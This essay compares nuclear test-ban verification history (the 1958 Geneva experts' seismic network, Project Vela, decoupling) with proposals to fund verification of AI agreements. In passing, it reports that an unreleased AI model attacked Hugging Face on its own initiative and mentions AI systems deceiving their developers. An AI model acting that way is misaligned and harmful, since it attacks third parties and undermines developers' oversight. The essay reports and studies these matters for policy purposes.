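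The first swing of the trace is often small, and background noise can hide it. A seismologist may then mistake the next swing, which goes the other way, for the first. The conference therefore accepted a Western rule that at least five suitably placed stations had to record a signal strong enough to show the direction of first motion. Under this rule, the number of stations needed depends on the smallest explosion of interest. A smaller event sends out weaker waves, so the five stations must be closer to it, and because it could happen anywhere, stations must be closer together everywhere.

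First motion is also easy to fake. Swapping a few wires in a seismograph makes it record an upward motion as a downward one, so an explosion looks like an earthquake. The Western scientists therefore would not rely on stations run entirely by the country under suspicion.

### Three networks

Yevgeni Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. He appears to have spaced them for picking up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere, a method with a longer range than the seismic one. For underground tests he counted on existing earthquake observatories and on features of the seismic signal besides first motion. The Western scientists considered first motion the only proven method and doubted that the observatories had good enough equipment. They estimated that Fedorov's posts alone would identify 5% of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50% at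 five kilotons and 90% at twenty. (Richards and Zavales apply these percentages to the existing seismic stations instead.)

Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, started instead with the assumption that the network should identify 90% of underground one-kiloton explosions. They applied the five-station rule and arrived at about 650 posts. The Americans called this a calculation, not a proposal, but Fedorov made clear that Moscow would not accept such a network.

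On 5 August William Penney, the leading British scientist, read out a third design for the Western side. It used the same method as Brown and Latter but raised the yield to five kilotons, which cut the number of land posts to between 160 and 170, plus about ten ships. That is roughly a quarter as many posts, so they could stand about twice as far apart on average. The Soviet delegation estimated that 130 posts would be enough for five kilotons, but it accepted the Western figure.

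| Design | Posts on land | What determined the spacing | Estimated ability underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Sound waves from explosions in the air | 90% of explosions at 20 kilotons (Western estimate) |
| American | About 650 | First motion at five stations | 90% of explosions at 1 kiloton |
| British | 160 to 170 | First motion at five stations | 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons |

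The British figure of 90% is the share of earthquakes that the network could recognise as earthquakes. The rest would remain suspected explosions. The experts expected 20 to 100 unidentified events a year at five kilotons or above, which implies 200 to 1,000 earthquakes of that size a year. The network would probably also record a one-kiloton explosion, but it could identify only a small percentage of the earthquakes that looked like one.

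The experts could use seismology to work out how many posts each yield required, but it gave them no reason to choose five kilotons. The Western side moved to that figure after Moscow rejected the network required for one kiloton. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who led the Western delegation, seems to have been uneasy about this. He suggested a report that listed the strengths and limits of all three systems, which would have left the choice to governments. Fedorov would agree only to a report with one system. Fisk also tried hard to find out from Washington whether the British design carried an acceptable risk, but got no assurance. The two sides settled on that design anyway on 11 August.

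Scoville was convinced afterward that the Soviet Union did not plan to cheat. Its scientists had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton tests, which a government planning small secret tests would hardly want. They had also made concessions, accepting the principle of on-site inspection and 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil with at least 30 people at each. They agreed to flights over national territory to collect radioactive dust, in the host country's aircraft with foreign observers on board. But the Soviet team also proposed the fewest posts, so it may have asked for high sensitivity only because it was optimistic about what a seismometer could do.

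### The experts' report and its gaps

The conference ended on 21 August with a communiqué announcing that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, with certain capabilities and limitations. Jacobson and Stein suspect that most readers took this to mean simply that controls would work. The limitations were in the full 53-page text, the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), dated a week later.

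The experts specified the equipment for each post and a spacing of about 1,000 kilometres in earthquake zones, 1,700 kilometres on quieter parts of the continents and up to 3,500 in quiet ocean areas. They were much less precise about inspections. If the network detected a suspicious event it couldn't identify, the international control organisation "can send an inspection group" to the site. The Western side had wanted any unexplained signal of a given size to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide each case separately, with a veto for every member. Either side could claim the wording supported its view. Since first motion alone could never prove an explosion, a veto over inspections could block the only means of confirming a violation.

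The experts also left open who would staff the posts. Fedorov thought that one or two foreign controllers at each would be enough, but the Western scientists considered the question political and declined to discuss it. The Americans wanted posts in China but had instructions not to mention the country, because their government did not recognise the communist government in Beijing. They asked for a "worldwide" system instead, and the report assigned posts to continents without naming countries.

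The conference discussed deliberate evasion very little. Bethe presented a paper arguing that decoupling would not work, a view he had reversed by the end of 1959. Other Americans described ways to shield an explosion or make it hard to identify, but the Soviet delegates made light of them, and the final report mentions such tricks only in passing. Edward Teller, a physicist and the best-known American opponent of a ban, complained that the conference had ignored evasion. He overstated the case, but his underlying complaint was fair, since nobody had tested the design against a determined cheat, even on paper.

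### Negotiations and a pause in testing

Within a day of the communiqué, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report and to stop American tests for a year from the start of talks on 31 October, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume testing. Britain made a similar offer. The State Department had wanted this, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission thought that a test ban by itself would endanger American security. As a compromise, the United States would extend the pause one year at a time, and only if inspections were working and other arms-control talks were making progress. Khrushchev accepted the date but objected that a one-year pause was meaningless, since preparing the next series of tests took about a year.

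The experts were only partly responsible for this. The Soviet halt to testing in March had already put Washington under pressure, and Eisenhower's science advisers had told him in the spring that he could risk a suspension once the American test series was over. The experts' report gave him an occasion to act. It also made it hard for either government to claim that controls were impossible, because both sides' scientists had signed it. That had little to do with the quality of the seismology. A report that described three options honestly might have been better science, but it would have committed the governments to less.

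The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In the two months before the pause began, all three powers tested as much as they could. The American tests included several underground explosions whose records would soon undercut the experts' estimates.

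## How naming a goal draws research money and official attention

American diplomats brought the records of the October 1958 tests to Geneva in January 1959. On this evidence, the network the experts had recommended could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. A physicist at the RAND Corporation had also calculated that decoupling could hide even large explosions. The controversy over these findings led Eisenhower's adviser Killian to appoint a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner.

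### What the Berkner panel asked for

The panel reported on 16 March 1959. Some of its advice, which Richards and Zavales summarise, was about improving the Geneva design. The panel suggested putting 100 seismometers at each control post instead of 10. Noise differs from one instrument to the next, so it partly cancels out when a seismologist adds the records together. If the noise is independent, adding n records improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √n, so 100 instruments should do about three times as well as 10. That would make the direction of first motion easier to read. The panel also suggested filling the earthquake zones with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, which it thought could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. The 1958 design spaced control posts about 1,000 kilometres apart in those zones, so there would be roughly 35 unmanned stations for every control post.

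The panel also wanted money for seismology in general. It asked the government to equip 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations with modern instruments as soon as possible. It also discussed putting seismometers in deep boreholes, setting off chemical explosions for research and using computers to reconstruct seismic waves. The panel outlined budgets of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for underground chemical and nuclear explosions. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

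The recommended $18 million was therefore about 26 times the old budget. Barth puts the rise at more than thirtyfold, and both figures can be right. Adding the explosions would have brought the first two years to $30 million each, or 43 times the old budget. Actual spending was also slightly higher than recommended. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or about $20 million a year over the roughly ten years from late 1959. That average is 29 times the old budget, so spending in a year only a little above it would be a more than thirtyfold rise. Much of the money went to building and running large groups of instruments, so research in the narrow sense grew by less.

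### Project Vela and the standard network

The Department of Defense started a research programme on 2 September 1959, less than six months after the panel reported, and funded it through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The programme became Project Vela. According to the National Research Council, it was a response to the Berkner report and aimed to detect smaller explosions, find reliable ways to identify them, and develop techniques for on-site inspection.

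Vela included a plan by the US Coast and Geodetic Survey for a World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which soon grew to about 125 stations, most outside the United States. Every station recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format. Until then, a station's records had rarely left the institution that owned them, and its instruments could not record both strong and weak signals. Few stations were comparable with one another. Of the stations that had recorded the two most useful American tests of 1958, fewer than thirty had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

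The government also decided to build seven small arrays in the United States, following the specifications of the 1958 experts, to listen for Soviet tests. The Fort Sill array was the first. Six stations of the standard network and one in Sweden detected the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961. In February 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet underground test on the day it happened, and supporters of a test ban took this as proof that monitoring from a distance could work. Several of the standard stations detected a French test in Algeria that May.

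As part of the plan, the researchers wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to calibrate their methods. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans could use these explosions to develop weapons, and the Defense Department did plan to attach weapons-effects experiments to them. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, so the United States postponed the nuclear explosions indefinitely and the researchers used chemical explosives instead.

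### What the researchers had found by 1962

Seismologists soon found that lowering an instrument into a deep borehole, away from surface noise, improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten. A tenfold gain equals one unit of magnitude, which on the American formula of the time corresponds to a yield about 32 (10^1.5) times smaller, while a fivefold gain corresponds to one about 11 times smaller. If noise were the only obstacle, a borehole station could therefore record half a kiloton about as clearly as a surface station recorded 5 to 16 kilotons. Filtering the combined records of many surface instruments also helped considerably, and seismometers on the ocean floor provided useful data.

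These gains were in detection, and clearer records are not enough by themselves to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. But identification also became less of a burden, because better data cut estimates of the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union by more than half. The earlier estimates had been extrapolated from the records of just two years, 1932 and 1936.

| | Around 1960 | During 1962 |
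|---|---|---|
| Shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 | 100 | 40 |
| Shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 | 600 | 170 |
| Soviet events a year, magnitude 4.75 or more, that would stay unidentified | About 67 | 10 to 15 |
| Inspections a year that Washington wanted in the Soviet Union | 20 | 8 to 10 |

The figure of 67 follows from the American proposal of February 1960, which set the quota at about 30% of unidentified events, or an expected 20 inspections a year. Washington thought 30% was enough to deter cheating. The same rule applied to the 1962 data would have given three to five inspections a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in the spring of 1962 the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold and proposed to ban all underground tests, so smaller suspicious events counted too. Even so, the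 research seems to have narrowed the technical gap between the two sides faster than Washington lowered its demand.

Some of the results made monitoring look harder. A bomb in loose, dry soil produced a signal only a seventh as strong as the same bomb in tuff, the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada site, though it would probably leave a visible crater. Signal strength also varied with direction. In December 1961, the United States set off GNOME, a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt formation. Analysts calculated that it was about 130 kilometres down, when it was at about 350 metres, because seismic waves travelled through the crust there at a different speed from the one they had assumed. Based on the calculated depth, they would have had to call it an earthquake.

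Research on cavities went slowly. Project Dribble, the part of Vela meant to test decoupling with real explosions, ran out of money after some exploratory drilling. When it resumed in September 1962, its engineers planned a cavity for a shot of only 0.1 kilotons and expected the cavity to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on it. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard decoupling would be, even without the need for secrecy.

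### Why the money came

The dates of the test-ban debate don't support the simple argument for early proposals, that scientists name a goal and funders then pay for the research. American seismology went on receiving about $0.7 million a year while governments discussed a ban from the mid-1950s, partly because nobody had yet contained a nuclear explosion underground, so a ban didn't obviously depend on seismologists. But the money still didn't come after the RAINIER test contained one, or after experts announced at Geneva that a control system was feasible. It came after new data made the experts' proposal look inadequate.

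Richards and Zavales attribute the new spending to the perceived failure of seismology to support a test ban and to the need for information about foreign underground tests. The first reason is well documented, since the disputed findings led to the Berkner panel, whose report led to Vela. The second shows in Vela's official purpose, which was to improve the nation's ability to detect and identify "foreign nuclear explosions", with or without a treaty. Vela also served the goal of a test ban from the start, because it paid for research on inspection techniques. These would have been of little use without a treaty, since the Soviet Union was not going to admit inspectors otherwise.

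Intelligence gathering mattered more as time went on. In 1963, when the Senate considered a treaty that left underground testing legal, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set four conditions for supporting it, including a large programme of American underground tests and better monitoring of other countries' tests. Governments didn't sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, but ARPA was still spending $31 million a year on seismology in 1970. That fell to $9 million by 1975, after most of the large arrays were in place. Signing the ban didn't guarantee money either. In 1997, the Defense Department planned $8.8 million for outside research on monitoring, whereas such research had received about $12 million a year from all agencies in the previous two years.

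Because the Geneva experts had written that their network would identify 90% of events at five kilotons, anyone could see how far it now fell short, and the Berkner panel could calculate what closing the gap would take. If the experts had recommended only that governments end nuclear tests and pay for research on monitoring, it is hard to see what would have failed in January 1959, or why Killian would have needed a panel. This counts against the advice to name only the goal. But a more specific proposal also has a drawback, since the shortfall that brought in the research money also weakened the case for the treaty. Richards and Zavales think the network, if built, would have performed far better than its designers expected, in which case the shortfall was partly an illusion.

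### How early the research would have had to start

Vela began in 1959, which gave seismologists less than four years before the final test-ban talks in July 1963. The method that eventually worked best compared surface waves with interior waves. In 1963 James Brune and others published a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of similar size. Later in the decade, Liebermann and Pomeroy measured a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9 for an American explosion in the Aleutian Islands. An earthquake with the same interior-wave magnitude should have reached about 6.1. They then used the method to identify two events in Algeria as nuclear explosions.

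Monitoring reached the level Washington wanted only in the late 1960s, eight to ten years after the first large budget. To have that capability ready for the Moscow talks, the United States would have had to start funding it between 1953 and 1955, before anyone had carried out a contained underground test and before most officials had thought about monitoring one.

Not all of the work had to wait for explosions, though. Better earthquake records needed only better seismographs, and seismologists had noticed some of the differences between explosions and earthquakes years before, while studying quarry blasts. An early programme could have paid for standard stations and a proper earthquake catalogue without knowing which method of identification would work. This would have been sensible, because first motion, the method everyone relied on in 1958, turned out to be very unreliable, and a network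 of general-purpose stations was useful for whatever replaced it. One candidate, based on the Harvard seismologist Don Leet's observation that explosions often lack a certain type of slower wave, did not become a dependable test until the 1990s.

### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The group asked for verification research most directly at its third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* from that meeting calls for agreements on emergency preparedness, for developers to prove that powerful models are safe before releasing them, and for "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into the funds, which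 would support research on ways for a state to confirm a developer's test results and, later, another state's declarations of large training runs.

The statement names three broad routes to this: independent audits, software records and mechanisms on chips. It doesn't choose among them. In the terms used for the 1958 network, it states a goal and several claims but commits to no mechanism. The IDAIS text calls for funding to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version Gardels reprints sets the target at a third, the statement's only number. It isn't clear which wording came first.

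The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive their developers. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the meeting called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", or limits on what an AI system may do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Verification was now a property the limits should have, whereas the Venice meeting had treated it as a research problem that needed funding.

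The subject changed again at the London meeting in 2026. The scientists warned that within a year people with little technical skill could carry out some cyberattacks now possible only for states, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on models and getting better at evaluating them. None of these is research on verifying agreements. The shift is understandable given the threat, but a funder who followed IDAIS from Venice to London would have heard three different requests in under two years.

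### What followed the statements

A proposal from an unofficial meeting can lead directly to government policy, as one did in the nuclear test-ban talks. In 1962, at a London meeting of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations that would need no staff. By the end of the year, the Soviet government had adopted the idea of these "black boxes" and suggested three sites for them. American and Soviet officials then discussed possible locations and exchanged data on the background noise at each. The talks broke down in January 1963, when the United States wanted at least seven stations and the Soviet Union would accept only three. The scientists had gained official attention within months, but for a specific device and from governments that were already negotiating.

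The evidence for IDAIS is less clear. Zhang, one of the group's founders, said that many governments, including China's, had used its statements as a reference in making policy. He was quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, which then housed the group's secretariat. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, makes a similar claim in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), writing that the first two statements have "informed" later official negotiations. That could mean that diplomats borrowed a proposal from them or only that somebody read them. The best-documented contact is that the scientists presented their Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials in person, and their Venice statement to a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, the former president of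 Ireland. These meetings show that the scientists had access to officials, but not what the officials did afterwards.

Money for AI safety research appeared soon after Venice. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that authorities from ten jurisdictions launched a network of AI safety institutes that November, and that the meeting allocated more than $11 million to research. The timing fits, but the money was for studying AI-generated content, not verification, and China was not one of the ten. Governments had also begun setting up such institutes before Venice, as the Venice statement acknowledges. The sum was tiny compared with the statement's standard of a third of AI research and development spending. Even if the world spent only $10 billion a year on AI research and development, a third of it would be about 300 times as much.

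The Shanghai statement coincided more closely with official action. The scientists signed it on the sidelines of the World AI Conference. According to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, and China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The scientists also called for an international body in their statement. But governments do not usually draft action plans during a conference, so the plan was probably well advanced before anyone signed the statement.

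Research funders may also have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international meeting on AI governance. Most participating groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which broadly means helping countries develop and use AI.

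### The Pacing the Frontier letter and the Institute for Progress

In late July 2026, more than 1,300 people working at leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*), and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this work. The request states little more than a goal, without specifying a mechanism or any numbers.

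In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a long response to the letter that examines its reasoning claim by claim. IFP complained that the signatories had not justified their claims and that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies. It then made 23 recommendations, six of them on verification technology. So a vague goal from people with unusual credibility led a policy group to work out the details within weeks.

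IFP's central proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models. The consortium would make grants and build sets of AI hardware on which researchers could test their designs and try to break them. A single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Later the consortium would coordinate building a data centre that outsiders could verify. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all of its work. The Berkner panel's $18 million, which was for seismology alone, would be roughly $200 million in today's prices.

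The consortium would also run prize competitions. The simplest would pay anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as distinguishing training from inference by power use, or producing cryptographic proofs of AI work more efficiently. These problems give a funder something measurable, much like the Berkner panel's gap, and a government can pay for solutions without first agreeing to a treaty or a compute threshold. In a more ambitious contest, teams would each receive a small cluster, sign mock agreements with one another and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

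IFP cites Vela as a precedent for a DARPA programme on AI verification and describes Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. But Vela began four years before that treaty, and much of its seismic research concerned underground tests, which the treaty didn't ban. In one way this history supports IFP's argument better, because it shows a government funding verification well before it had an agreement to verify. However, the US government was already in formal negotiations and badly wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing.

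IFP seems to understand that a treaty alone may not attract money. It prefers measures that would be worth having even if automated AI research never became dangerous, and it presents verification as useful beyond treaties, since companies could use it to hold each other to security measures that none of them would pay for alone. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep their chips and what they do with them, so its proposals combine the same two motives that were behind Vela.

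IFP wrote that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on technical AI verification, and that no organisation was responsible for making sure the technology would be ready if governments needed it soon. Some public money had reached the field by then, including government funding for the team that attacks the mechanisms on Lucid's testbed. But the larger American programmes in IFP's report, at DARPA and the National Science Foundation, were still proposals. IFP warned that without new technology, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down.

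Of the bills IFP supports, the Chip Security Act comes closest to verification. It would require AI chips to report their location without revealing what their owners do with them, and its purpose is to stop smuggling to China. If Congress passes it, engineers may well improve a mechanism that a future agreement could use, but neither IDAIS nor the Pacing letter would deserve much of the credit. Rivalry with China would have prompted the funding, as rivalry with the Soviet Union did for much of Vela. However, a seismic station in a friendly country could monitor Soviet tests without Moscow's approval, whereas a location check designed to enforce American export controls is likely to make Chinese officials suspicious of the same device in a treaty.

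### The US-China dialogue

The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is due to continue by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The reported agenda consists of incident notices and model-testing practices. IFP had wanted the two governments to use the dialogue to develop common guidelines for automated AI research and to begin discussing which verification technologies to use and whether to check each other directly or rely on a third party.

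There is no documented link between the dialogue and any of the statements. IFP's report did not cause the September talks, since it already refers to them as an opportunity. The agenda does overlap with the Venice statement, but in the part on emergency preparedness, which asked governments to share reports of incidents. That statement was two years old, and governments had a more immediate reason to want a channel for incidents. That summer an unreleased OpenAI model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own initiative, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported incidents of their own. These incidents may well have prompted officials to start talking in 2026, just as officials started funding seismology in 1959 after something went wrong.

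Testing is the agenda item that could lead to verification. Dong wants Chinese and American scientists to jointly work out which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should provide, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing the model's weights or trade secrets. If the November exchange reaches the question of outside checks, the two governments will be discussing a verification problem, even if they don't call it that. If they only exchange test methods, each side will still have to trust the other's results.

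## How early proposals are discredited

The shortfall that brought seismologists research money also discredited the Geneva network. On 5 January 1959, less than five months after the experts finished their report, the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart at an informal meeting that the report had been too optimistic. Over the following months, new measurements and a new theory of how to cheat undermined confidence in the network, and Washington opponents of a test ban made good use of both.

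### New data from Hardtack II

In October 1958, just before the pause in testing began, the United States completed Operation Hardtack II, a series of 37 weapons and safety tests. Some were underground, but accounts differ on how much seismologists could learn from them. Barth counts seven underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight, and say that only LOGAN, at 5 kilotons, and BLANCA, at 19 (22 according to Barth), gave data good enough to judge the network. The two accounts may reflect different standards, since a wave can be clear enough to measure and still reveal little about how a worldwide network would perform. The experts had designed the network using data from one explosion, and the case against it was based on between two and five more.

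The new records suggested that an underground explosion makes a weaker signal than the experts had assumed. American seismologists decided that the seven best stations near RAINIER had given unusually large readings in 1957, and they lowered their estimate of the explosion's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so a weaker signal has to be distinguished from more of them. Wadsworth said that the number of earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion might be ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate. First motion was also harder to read than analysts had assumed. They had required the first swing of the trace to be twice as large as the background noise, and now wanted it to be three times as large.

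Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, quantified this for a Senate subcommittee. The Geneva experts had expected 20 to 100 unidentified events a year at five kilotons or above. Romney said the number was probably 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. If each of those had led to an inspection, as the Western side had wanted at Geneva, inspectors would have visited sites in the two countries at least twice a week and perhaps more than once a day.

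### The big hole

Decoupling was a more awkward problem, because it would remain even if the network worked perfectly. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Air Force, developed the theory in 1958 at Teller's suggestion. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. If it explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough that the rock flexes and springs back. Albert Latter, one of the theory's main developers, calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

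By the formula that American seismologists used in 1959, a 300-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.1. Latter's cavity would divide the signal by 300. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, that lowers the magnitude by about 2.5, to about 3.65, the same as an ordinary one-kiloton explosion. A country could therefore test a weapon 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and produce a signal that the Geneva network could seldom tell from an earthquake's.

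The Berkner panel looked at the same theory in March 1959 and thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely, depending on the rock. If a network can identify explosions of 5 kilotons, a cheating country could hide an explosion of about 50 kilotons with a tenfold reduction and 1,500 kilotons with a 300-fold reduction. Both figures assume that the country can dig the cavity without anyone noticing. Whether it can is an engineering question that Latter's theory didn't cover.

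Critics of the theory could not dismiss it as a trick by opponents of a ban, because Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, presented it at Geneva alongside Latter. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, since the idea implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Their resentment is understandable, but a network is untested until someone has tried to defeat it. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory and said only that nobody had proved it would work in practice, whereas Barth writes that they rejected it as speculation.

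Experiments soon gave the theory some support. The British set off small TNT charges in cavities in the summer of 1959, and an American series, Project COWBOY, did the same in 1960. COWBOY confirmed the principle but suggested that decoupling weakened signals by a factor of less than 300. Even so, Romney told Congress in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken a signal 200-fold.

### Critics at home

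Teller had made up his mind before most of this evidence arrived. In a 1958 article he compared monitoring a ban to police chasing bootleggers, and thought the bootleggers had the advantage. He and others regarded the Conference of Experts as a Soviet propaganda victory. On 31 January 1963, the day the American-Soviet talks on automatic stations broke down, he told a group of influential Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium.

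Better seismology probably wouldn't have changed Teller's mind. Later that year he also opposed the limited treaty, which allowed underground tests and needed no control posts, because he thought the United States had to test in the atmosphere to learn about the effects of weapons. Someone who opposes an agreement for a reason like this can still gain by attacking its verification, since a technical flaw may persuade people who don't share that reason.

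Cost estimates could also discredit a proposal. In May 1960 the United States was about to propose 21 control posts on Soviet territory when Secretary of State Christian Herter learned of a study sponsored by the Defense Department. It put the cost of installing them at $1 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $50 million to $240 million per post. The planners had assumed that the United States would build large airfields in the Soviet Union and hire icebreakers to bring in supplies. Officials found the estimate inflated and threw out the study a few weeks later.

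Because of the doubts about the network, the United States began to ask for a smaller treaty as well as a better network. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, the only ones he thought could be policed. Khrushchev angrily rejected this and said that all tests could be policed. In February 1960 the United States retreated further from a comprehensive ban, proposing to leave underground tests below magnitude 4.75 legal.

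### The argument over one kiloton

For months Soviet diplomats refused to discuss the Hardtack data. They gave way in November 1959 and sent scientists to Geneva for Technical Working Group 2, which met until December. The Americans had instructions to update the estimates of what the network could do. Fedorov, who again led the Soviet side, wanted to preserve the 1958 report as the basis for a treaty and treated it almost as a legal text.

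The scientists first argued about the instrument. The Americans had used the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available. The Soviet delegation repeated its complaint that this wasn't the 1958 model, and added that it distorted signals. Fisk, who led the Americans, answered that no existing instrument, Soviet or otherwise, met the specification. Fedorov replied that the experts' report, unlike the Bible, could not be interpreted in many ways.

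The American and Soviet scientists also disagreed about which readings to use. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, a layer of the earth's upper mantle spreads the waves out, so stations record them weakly or not at all. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out the readings from this "shadow zone" and those from two California stations that seemed too low. His average magnitude for BLANCA was 5.1, while the Americans, who used every reading, got 4.8. Either method is defensible. Scientists often exclude readings with a known bias, but if they choose the exclusions after seeing the data, they can influence the result. John Tukey, a mathematician on the American side, said that a statistician who worked like Riznichenko "would be looked at in a very peculiar way" by the rest of the profession.

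Each delegation then fitted its own line to the magnitudes, with M as the magnitude and Y as the yield in kilotons:

United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 on the American formula and 4.2 on the Soviet one. The gap narrows as explosions get larger and closes at about 45 kilotons. The two sides therefore nearly agreed about large explosions, which were easy to monitor anyway, but whether a ban could be enforced depended on the small ones, where they disagreed most.

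| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Gap | Comparable earthquakes, American count relative to Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 | 3.5 times as many |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 | 2.1 times as many |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 | 1.3 times as many |

The last column is based on a rule of thumb in seismology that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The estimates for the Soviet Union at the time, 100 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above 4.0, fit this rule well. A gap of 0.55 in magnitude therefore means 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as many earthquakes.

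The American delegation estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as large as a one-kiloton explosion. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7,000, close to the Soviet delegation's first figure of 7,400, so the gap between the formulas explains nearly all of the disagreement to that point. In its final report, the Soviet delegation lowered its estimate to 3,000, less than a third of the 10,000 that both sides had accepted in 1958. The formulas alone can't account for that further drop. The choice of magnitude scale may explain some of it, because seismologists had three scales that didn't quite match and the delegations also argued over which to use.

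Picking out explosions among 25,000 similar earthquakes is much harder for a network than among 3,000. Each delegation reached the number that suited its government, and Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a ban. He found no sign in the records that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data covered so few explosions that honest people could draw either line. By 1960 Romney was apparently using a formula that started at 3.9, about halfway between the two, and rose at the Soviet rate of two-thirds.

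The working group couldn't agree on a joint statement. It issued a record of its proceedings with one annex of agreed improvements and three more in which the Soviet, British and American delegations each gave their own views.

### The network in hindsight

The figures that discredited the network turned out to be further from the truth than the ones they replaced. Richards and Zavales compared Romney's testimony with what seismologists had learned by the 1990s:

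| | Romney, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide, magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that the proposed network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |

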